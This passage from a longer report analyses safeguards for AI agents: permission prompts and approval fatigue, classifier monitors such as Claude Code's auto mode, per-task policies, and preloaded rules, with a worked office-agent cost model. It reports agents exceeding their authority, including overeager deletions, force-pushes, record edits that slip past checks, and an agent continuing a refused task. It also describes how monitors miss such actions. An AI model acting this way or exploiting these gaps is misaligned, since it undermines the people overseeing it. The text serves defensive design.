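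Pooled experience, like a shared blocklist, is most useful for facts about outsiders. A company that provides agents to many firms could recognise a fraudulent supplier that is new to one of them. Pooling users' preferences can at best provide a starting guess. As with Stripe's cards, a supplier's good record does not show that today's message comes from that supplier.

Extra checks work only if they address the right risk. The Reserve Bank of India reports that account takeovers now cause a negligible share of fraud, and that most victims authorise the payments themselves after being deceived. Confirming the customer's identity does not prevent this kind of fraud. The bank also warns that criminals may persuade victims to exempt a payment from a delay. It therefore proposes that a trusted person, who is less likely to be under the same pressure, approve large transfers by customers aged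 70 or over.

For an agent, the cheapest useful check is often a phone call. If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, the office manager can call the number already on file, not the one in the email. Suppose the call costs 5 dollars in time and always exposes a fraud. If 2% of such changes are fraudulent, the call is worth making for any payment above 250 dollars. A call would not have prevented the original leak, because the bookkeeper was genuine and somebody had to look at the attachment to catch the problem.

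## What permission prompts cost and what they catch

Asking for permission first looked like the cheapest default for the office agent, at 60 dollars a week, but that estimate holds only if the reviewer never approves a harmful action. Studies of phone users and of people supervising agents show that reviewers approve many harmful actions. If the firm's reviewer caught them at the rate found in the largest controlled experiment, asking would cost the firm more than four times as much as blocking every unfamiliar action.

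### One answer for every later request

Android phones once made users accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Android 6 instead prompted users the first time an app requested a particular type of data, such as the phone's location, and reused the answer for the app's later requests for that data. This system, known as ask-on-first-use, combines an ask-first default with a very simple form of learning.

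In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested how well a user's first answer predicted later ones. They gave 131 people phones running a modified version of Android, which asked about once a day whether the user would have allowed a request that an app had just made. For a typical participant, reusing the first answer gave the wrong result 15.4% of the time. A classifier that also considered the circumstances, such as whether the app was visible on the screen, was wrong 3.2% of the time with a similar number of prompts, about 12 per person. Even with eight prompts, its error rate was 7.4%, according to *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, a slide presentation by Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues.

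The first answer is often wrong for later requests because they come in different circumstances. Someone using a map to find an address will share their location, but may not want the app to track them in the background. The first request can also be harmless when later ones are not. In earlier research that Wijesekera and colleagues cite, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. For example, an app might first check only whether the phone has a location service, but approving that check would also approve every later reading of the location. The 2017 study left such requests out, so Android's real error rate was probably higher than 15.4%.

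The accuracy of ask-on-first-use also differed greatly between two groups of users. About half of the participants allowed or denied nearly everything, and for them the first answer was right about 93% of the time. For the others, whose decisions depended more on the circumstances, it was right only about 64% of the time.

Asking more questions improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers simulated a version that asked only twice, once for visible apps and once for apps in the background, and reused those answers for all other requests. It was right 81.5% of the time. A version that asked about 17 times, once for each new combination of data type, visibility and app on the screen, was right 84.6% of the time. Asking about every request was not feasible, because apps made a sensitive request about once every six seconds.

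In that study, a refusal had no effect on the app, which made refusing easy, and participants wanted to refuse 60% of requests. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, then gave 37 people phones that enforced their answers for a week. The refusal rate fell to 24%, but people's first answers still matched their later preferences only 80% of the time. In two thirds of the errors, an app received data that its user wanted to withhold. The classifier matched 90% of preferences when it ran on the phones, and an improved version run on the data afterwards matched 95%.

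Almost a third of the participants in the field test didn't know that their answer would apply to all of an app's later requests. One expected it to cover only a single use. A safeguard that stores such an answer as a general rule enforces a decision the user didn't knowingly make.

### What reviewers catch

Programmers who use coding agents can see more prompts in a day than the phone users saw in a month. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) a few months earlier.

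A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 98% of the office agent's new contexts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. The only way to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one is to see how they respond to dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task and answered the agent's prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

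Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, the loss of attention as a person answers more prompts. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The decline may also be partly a selection effect, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They didn't know what the test was about, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own classifier. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant prompts were "clearly not going to result in safe behavior." He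 noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

People did much better in a public browser game. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught two thirds of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were looking for them. In ordinary work, a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Expectation probably explains much of the gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment, but perhaps not all of it, because the two used different commands and different people.

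About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused a routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time.

Some threats were also much easier to spot than others. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that reached outside the task, such as reading stored passwords. The office agent's most serious risks are leaks, which look more like the commands that reached outside the task.

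*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to the office example. It asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. This is only a rough guide to how well they would catch harm, because some of the extra actions were mild, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. But 35% let the agent read private messages, which the task did not require.

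### The office agent with a realistic reviewer

As before, asking costs the office firm 60 dollars a week for the prompts, plus 3,000 dollars times the share of sensitive cases that the reviewer wrongly approves. The table shows this cost at each measured catch rate. Its last column shows the losses per sensitive context for which asking is cheaper than both allowing and denying.

| Share caught | Where the rate comes from | Weekly cost of asking | Asking is cheapest for losses of |
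|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 prompts | $2,910 | no amount |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | $2,652 | about $370 to $510 |
| 59.6% | Yan, approval of every action | $1,272 | about $85 to $1,090 |
| 66.3% | Wauters, average player | $1,071 | about $75 to $1,310 |
| 82.4% | break-even with denying | $588 | about $60 to $2,500 |
| 100% | perfect reviewer | $60 | $50 or more |

With the 13.6% catch rate, asking costs 2,652 dollars a week, only 348 dollars less than allowing everything and far more than the 588 dollars for denying. Wrong approvals account for 2,592 dollars of that, so making the prompts quicker to answer would barely help. None of these studies found an average catch rate as high as the break-even of 82%.

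The last column also changes the office agent's routing table, which assumed a reviewer who misses only 10% of sensitive cases. With a reviewer who misses 86%, the upper limit for asking falls from about 4,400 dollars to about 510. Below about 370 dollars, the reviewer catches too little to justify the interruption.

These figures somewhat favor denying over asking, because they assume that the office manager lifts only the mistaken blocks. If the manager can lift a block with one careless click, the block is just another permission prompt. A manager who also lifted 86% of the harmful blocks would raise the cost of denying to 3,180 dollars. Denying works better if the manager has to do the blocked job by hand, since a person who picks out the salary figures is likely to notice the sick notes.

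A block is also less disruptive if the agent can keep working. In the 2018 field test, phones that blocked an app's request usually gave it harmless substitute data, such as a recording of whale song instead of sound from the microphone. The phones blocked more than 2,000 requests per person per day, yet most participants' apps raised only about three security errors a day. The office agent's safeguard could similarly replace the personnel folder with a copy containing only the salary figures.

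An owner can measure their own reviewer's catch rate instead of relying on other people's. Software can occasionally show the reviewer a request for something clearly unacceptable, without ever carrying it out. If the reviewer refuses 16 such requests in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that the catch rate is above the break-even of 82%, provided that the test requests are as hard to spot as real ones. Planted requests may also keep the reviewer alert, because refusals would be less rare.

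### Why people approve harmful actions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people using an agent are trying to reach their own goal while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. A permission prompt interrupts their work so that they can judge a step, and the quickest way to resume is to approve it.

Many users admit that they don't read prompts closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of software practitioners in which 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. These figures probably understate the problem, because people tend to overestimate their own diligence. One interviewee explained that reading every request would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

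Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make reviewers careful.

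Prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, permission to run a setup program looks routine but covers whatever code the program contains.

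Adding the missing information somewhere on the screen may not be enough. In the approval game, some familiar-looking commands ran scripts that sent data to an outside server. The scripts' contents appeared just above the prompt, but players still approved these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of that kind.

A more cautious safeguard can be less safe if its reviewers tire easily. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect by treating human attention as a limited budget, so each unnecessary prompt leaves less attention for the next one. In the model, the safest policy sends only some risky actions to a person. The work did not test human reviewers, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests the effect is real.

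### Approvals that cover too much

People who are tired of prompts can also switch them off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python. A rule allowing any Python program is nearly as broad as one allowing any shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off entirely.

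A user may write such a rule to avoid being asked about one harmless script, but the rule also covers everything else the language can do, so the safeguard never treats the agent's first use of those capabilities as new. Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Any learning safeguard could apply a similar test before accepting a rule.

Storing an answer makes a mistake more expensive, because one wrong approval then costs the office firm an expected 2,500 dollars instead of 500. With a 13.6% catch rate, and assuming that each decision is independent, asking every time would reduce the weekly loss from harmful actions from 2,592 to about 1,680 dollars. But if a typical harmless context comes up 50 times, each week's new contexts would also produce about 2,940 prompts. At a dollar each, they would cost more than they save, and the reviewer's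 catch rate would fall with that many prompts.

The better compromise is to store answers but keep them narrow. In the phone studies, including the app's visibility in the stored answer led to more prompts without making the answers more accurate, so the choice of details matters. For the office agent, the essential details are the type of data and the recipient. A rule that allows sending invoices to the bookkeeper saves nearly as many prompts as one that allows sending any file, but it does not cover the sick notes. One-time approval should be the default, so that users have to choose a lasting rule knowingly.

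A safeguard should also be slow to treat approvals as evidence that a context is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. In the running example, a new context has a 2% chance of being sensitive. If the reviewer approves 86.4% of sensitive actions and nearly all harmless ones, an approval lowers that chance only to about 1.7%. It would take 12 independent approvals to lower it below 0.4%, where allowing becomes better than denying. Twelve quick clicks by the same person are not independent, so they would not be enough. If the reviewer instead caught 82% of sensitive actions, one approval would be enough.

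### Fewer and better questions

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though it does not show that they would notice a danger in one, because they may mostly reject plans that would not produce what they want.

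Approving a plan would not have prevented the leak of the personnel folder. "Send the quarter's salary figures to the bookkeeper" is a reasonable plan, and the sick notes become a problem only once the agent has attached the folder. The safeguard therefore needs to check again before an irreversible step. Its prompt should say that the email would send pay slips, sick notes and two disciplinary letters to someone outside the firm, and that nobody could take them back. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. The software should base the description on the attachment itself, not on the agent's account of it.

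Clear descriptions are not enough, though. Everyone in Yan's study saw plain-language descriptions of the agent's actions, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and many still approved actions that nobody had requested. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, while the other group blocked about 60%.

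The reason for the difference is unclear. The group with rules saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the two approval rates are not strictly comparable. Choosing "ask" may also have felt like a precaution in itself. People did not reliably stick to their earlier preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take an action but had then set the relevant rule to "ask". When prompted, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Participants in all the groups felt in control, so an owner can't judge a permission system by how safe its users feel.

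An owner should therefore decide as much as possible in advance and choose "never" where it is justified. In the study, "never" would have blocked all the unrequested access to private information without stopping any useful action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The office firm can forbid the agent to send sick notes or disciplinary letters to outsiders. Anyone who needs an exception can send the document by hand.

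Yan also suggests ways to ask the user fewer questions. After several approvals for the same recipient, the software could ask the user to confirm a rule for that recipient, while messages to new recipients would still need approval. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel before the agent goes ahead, though this helps only if someone is watching.

An agent should ask few enough questions that a person can think about each one. In the 2018 phone study, people received up to four prompts a day, and only three of the 37 mentioned being annoyed. The study lasted a week, so it does not show that people would keep paying attention for months. The office agent would ask roughly 12 questions per working day if it asked about every new context. Fixed prohibitions, spending limits and automatic permission for easily reversible actions could remove most of those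 questions.

A refusal also needs a clear scope, because an agent may look for another way to do what the user refused. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. A prompt should therefore let the user choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. If the office manager refuses to let the agent attach the sick notes to an email, and the safeguard records only a ban on attaching those files, the agent could still paste their contents into the body.

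## Letting a general classifier decide when there is no history

Fixed defaults treat most new contexts alike, and prompts depend on the attention of whoever answers them. Another approach is to use a general classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each new action based on whether it judges that the user would accept it. The classifier needs no experience of the particular context, so it can serve as a base safeguard from the first day. For example, it can recognise that deleting a customer database is dangerous even at a firm it has never worked for.

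The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026, and Willison wrote about the launch the same day in a blog post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex a month later.

### How auto mode decides

In the original design, which Anthropic describes in detail, a tool call goes through up to four steps:

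1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
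4. If the filter flags the call, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore continue the job, usually after one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

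At first, the classifier treats only the current repository (the project's files and their history) as trusted. All other websites, storage services and accounts are external until someone lists them in the settings. An unfamiliar destination therefore counts against an action, whereas Graham's spam filter scored an unfamiliar word as slightly innocent.

Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised unless the user's messages cover it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (parallel versions of the code), and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. More than twenty other rules block particular kinds of action, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside or turning off logs.

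The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or the tools' results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the classifier missed more actions that went too far. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

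This design has a drawback for an agent that handles documents. If the office agent tried to email the personnel folder, the classifier would receive the request for salary figures and the names of the attached files, but not their contents. It would probably detect the problem if a file was called "sick note", but not if it was a scan called "0417".

Anthropic has since added a check on reading. According to its current documentation, Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders. But one of the possible answers allows all such reads from then on without asking again, whichever folder the file is in.

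### Error rates in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic measured false alarms on real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on two sets of harmful actions: real "overeager" actions, in which an agent exceeded its authority while trying to help, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
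| Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. That is a reasonable trade for a programmer who would otherwise turn the checks off, though not necessarily for a firm where one miss is very expensive.

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of the miss rates but also the least precise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

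OpenAI's figures are similar. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to the rest of the computer, and Auto-review judges only the actions that would reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and Auto-review denied seven. In a separate test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

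By August, Anthropic also had evidence from the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. Auto mode's performance did not decline in long sessions, while the testers' did. The testers refused only six of the 116 planted commands that auto mode allowed, so having a tester review what the classifier let through would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

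Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across Apollo's test sets fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests it did not just learn Apollo's examples. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

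A third result is weak evidence that the classifier works. In an outside evaluation of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any safeguard, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a test that avoids this problem. It gives a safeguard calls that a task doesn't need, whether or not any agent proposed them, and measures how many the safeguard would allow, giving more weight to the more harmful ones. They tested five safeguards, including auto mode, and found that attack success rates did not predict the results. This is a good test for cold starts because a safeguard may never have had to judge the call that matters.

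Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By November, it was the default for interactive work on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps, so general classifiers will increasingly judge office work as well as code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

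### When consent stretches too far

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code). That request doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

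The office manager's request names the bookkeeper and implies using the personnel folder, so a classifier could easily treat it as permission for the whole email, although the request covers only the salary figures. A learning safeguard makes the same error when it stores too broad a lesson, but a classifier can make it without any stored lessons.

Anthropic's current rules set a stricter standard for lifting a block. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers only one action. If the agent is sending sensitive details to other people, the user must have authorised sharing those details with that particular recipient. That rule would probably stop the office agent from sending the sick notes, if the classifier could tell they were there.

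If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, and the software may drop the message containing it when shortening a long session. A ban that must hold therefore belongs in a fixed rule.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete files and branches. The requests had clear goals but often vague limits. For instance, a user might ask to "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs in the queue had very similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond the permitted targets and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions.

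Some of the harmful actions never reached the classifier. The test kept its records of jobs and files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those records instead. Auto mode doesn't check edits in that folder, so all 51 harmful edits went through. The agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to evade the safeguard, but an ordinary edit to these records had the effect of a deletion. An office agent could do similar damage in a shared spreadsheet that controls payments.

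Even among the 91 harmful actions that the classifier examined, it missed 70.3%. This is much higher than 17% mainly because the cases were chosen differently. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents in ordinary work that somebody had recognised as wrong, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They warn that the two rates are not comparable.

On these cases, the classifier did about as well as blocking three actions in ten at random would have. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions it examined and 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

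Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found out why in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, when they repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code allowed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Codex 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%). These rates aren't a fair comparison of the products, because each product judged only its own agent's actions, but they show that the problem isn't specific to Anthropic. Codex caught only 7% of forbidden actions here, after catching about 90% of overeager actions in OpenAI's test.

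For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, so the two teams disagree about how fully the requests stated those limits. If Yang and colleagues are right, the 81% mostly measures how badly a classifier guesses rules it was never given. The misses can still do harm, because a colleague could lose files whether or not the classifier was told the rule.

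### What general judgement cannot know

A more capable classifier doesn't solve this problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced each product's checking model with a stronger one from the same company, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from ten to one for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

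More information about the targets didn't help much either. In a test of nine models, the pooled miss rate was 58% with the usual information and 59% when the models also had tool results and facts such as who owned each file. Identifying a file as a colleague's helps only if the classifier also treats colleagues' files as off limits.

When Yang and colleagues added a rule to each request saying which targets the agent could change, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. With the rules in place, tool results did help, cutting the pooled miss rate from 9% to 2%. The agents also behaved better, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs. However, the rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a real firm's rules would have gaps.

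*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) shows that some cases are impossible to judge without local knowledge. It contains 142 tasks, each in two versions that differ in what the organisation has authorised. In 140 tasks, both versions have the same initial text. A classifier that reads only this text and always gives the same answer to the same input can judge at most one version correctly. One that guesses at random will get both right a quarter of the time.

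Private meanings cause the same difficulty. Suppose staff at the office firm say "the Maple file" when they mean a list of planned redundancies. Nothing in that name would lead a general classifier to treat an email about Maple as sensitive. The classifier also has no record that the firm lets its bookkeeper, but not its accountant, see salaries. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation accordingly describes the feature as a complement to an organisation's own policy, not a replacement for it.

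A safeguard can find other missing facts if it looks for them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had explicitly requested but that did more than its name suggested. One command overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox, then shows the approving model a short report of what changed. A typical decision takes about three seconds.

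### Writing a policy for each task

A model can also make its judgement before the agent starts work. In Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built around their checkpoint between planner and executor, a language model writes a policy for each task. Ordinary software then blocks every action the policy doesn't allow.

In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require it. Each rule comes with a written reason, so a person can check the policy in advance.

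The model that writes the policy receives only the request and information the developer has decided to trust, such as the user's address book and the names of files. It doesn't receive the contents of emails, so an attacker's message can't change the policy. Ordinary code enforces the policy, so nobody can get an exception by arguing for one once the task has begun.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four policies on 20 tasks involving files and email:

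| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked the inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 | no |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The last column refers to an email asking the recipient to forward messages about security problems. Without restrictions, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the task was to carry out the requests in urgent emails. With Conseca, the agent completed about two fewer tasks than it did without restrictions, partly because Conseca blocked steps that were useful but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for a summary.

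The results show that a policy can fit the task without stopping most of the work, but they don't include a miss rate. The tasks were artificial, the security test used a single planted email, and the model that wrote the policies, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now several generations old. Overly tight policies remain a problem in later work on a related design. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two classifiers and found that they withheld a permission the agent needed in 11% and 21% of tasks.

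Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits of Conseca. The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what is normal in that setting, and Conseca, like auto mode, has no access to the firm's unwritten rules. The model also can't foresee actions that depend on material it isn't allowed to see. If the office manager asks the agent to "do what the bookkeeper's email asks", the policy has to be either too loose or too strict. Conseca might still do well on the salary request, because a policy that allowed only one email to the bookkeeper, with one named spreadsheet, would have kept the sick notes inside the firm.

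### What a classifier would cost the office firm

In the running example, allowing everything costs 3,000 dollars a week, and denying everything unfamiliar costs 588 dollars. If a classifier judges the 60 new contexts instead, misses cost the miss rate times 3,000 dollars, and false alarms cost the false-alarm rate times 588 dollars.

| Error rates from | Misses | Loss from misses | False alarms | Cost of false alarms |
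|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March, fast filter alone | 6.6% | $198 | 8.5% | $50 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, rules stated | 8% | $240 | 2% | $12 |
| Anthropic, August, planted commands | 11% | $330 | not reported | unknown |
| Anthropic, March, both stages | 17% | $510 | 0.4% | $2 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, rules not stated | 54% | $1,620 | 37% | $218 |
| Ji and colleagues | 81% | $2,430 | 19.8% | $116 |

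A classifier that raises few false alarms is cheaper than denying if it misses less than about 20% of the sensitive cases. The 17% miss rate is just below that limit, but its confidence interval extends well above it. An owner who relied on this figure therefore could not be sure that the classifier was the better choice, particularly since all these rates come from coding. The fast filter alone would cost less than half as much as the full two-stage check, because the firm loses much more from a miss than from a false alarm.

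The table also assumes that the classifier always gives the same verdict in the same context, but real verdicts vary. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. If each verdict independently had an 11% chance of being a miss, an agent that tried an action three times would have about a 30% chance of getting it through before the software asked the user.

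Variation matters even more over months. If a sensitive context keeps coming up and the safeguard does not store its blocks, the classifier will let some of the harmful uses through. People will still report only one in five of those, so the firm eventually suffers the same five harmful uses as it would with no classifier, only later. If somebody confirms the first block and the safeguard stores it, the expected loss at an 11% miss rate falls to about $70 a week.

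## Preparing the safeguard before its first use

General classifiers did much better once someone stated the rules they were supposed to apply. An owner can supply many of those rules before the agent starts work, and they save the most money at launch. After its first 1,000 calls, the office agent still enters about 250 new contexts a week, and allowing everything costs $12,500 a week. If prepared rules covered 80% of the sensitive contexts, they would save $10,000 that week. Once the agent enters only 60 new contexts a week, the same rules would save $2,400 a week.

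Which contexts the owner should prepare for depends on the safeguard's default. Under default-allow, only rules about sensitive contexts help. Under default-deny, the useful rules are those about harmless contexts, because each one prevents a wrong block.

### Lists that ship with the product

Web browsers also have a cold-start problem. Under a standard called HSTS, a website can require a browser to use only encrypted connections for future visits. The browser stores this rule, but it has to reach the site once to receive it. If that first visit starts from an unencrypted link, an attacker on the network can intercept the connection before the rule arrives. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) describes two remedies. The browser's maker can ship a preloaded list of sites that require encryption, or users can set the rule for a site before they visit it.

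A preloaded list closes the gap completely, but only for the sites on it. It also needs a lot of upkeep. The HSTS preload list had 120,699 entries, according to APNIC's *HSTS preload adoption and challenges* (2023). DeBlasio (2023), in *FYI*, told other browser developers that the list shrank by almost half when its maintainers began to enforce their own entry requirements that year. New entries can take several months to reach Chrome's users, and removals take six weeks or more.

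Copies of the same list can also differ. Sayre reported on a mailing list that several browsers had preloaded certain groups of addresses on Macs but not on iPhones. The discrepancy lasted more than a year, and no browser maker seemed to know about it. An owner who relies on a shipped list should test a few entries on every device the agent uses.

Learned rules protect users only while the software keeps them. APNIC points out that private browsing windows discard learned HSTS rules when they close, so the next visit is like the first. An agent that starts each session with an empty memory would have the same problem unless its safeguard stores what it has learned outside that memory.

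SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, has a different weakness at first use. Each server has a cryptographic key that identifies it, and ideally the user's computer knows the key in advance. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) also describes a looser method, usually called trust on first use. The computer accepts whatever key the server presents on the first connection, saves it, and compares it with the key presented on every later connection.

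This detects an impostor who appears later, but not one who is there from the start, because the computer then saves the impostor's key as the genuine one. Ylonen and Lonvick advised against accepting unchecked keys by default. They kept the option because no system for certifying keys was widespread, and people who found a secure protocol too hard to use would have stayed with older, much weaker ones.

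If the office agent saved the bookkeeper's address from the first email claiming to come from the bookkeeper, it would be trusting on first use. The owner can avoid this by entering known addresses and bank details from the firm's records before launch. If a contact is missing from the records, the owner can confirm their details by phone. Ylonen and Lonvick likewise suggest verifying a server's key by reading out a short fingerprint of it over the phone.

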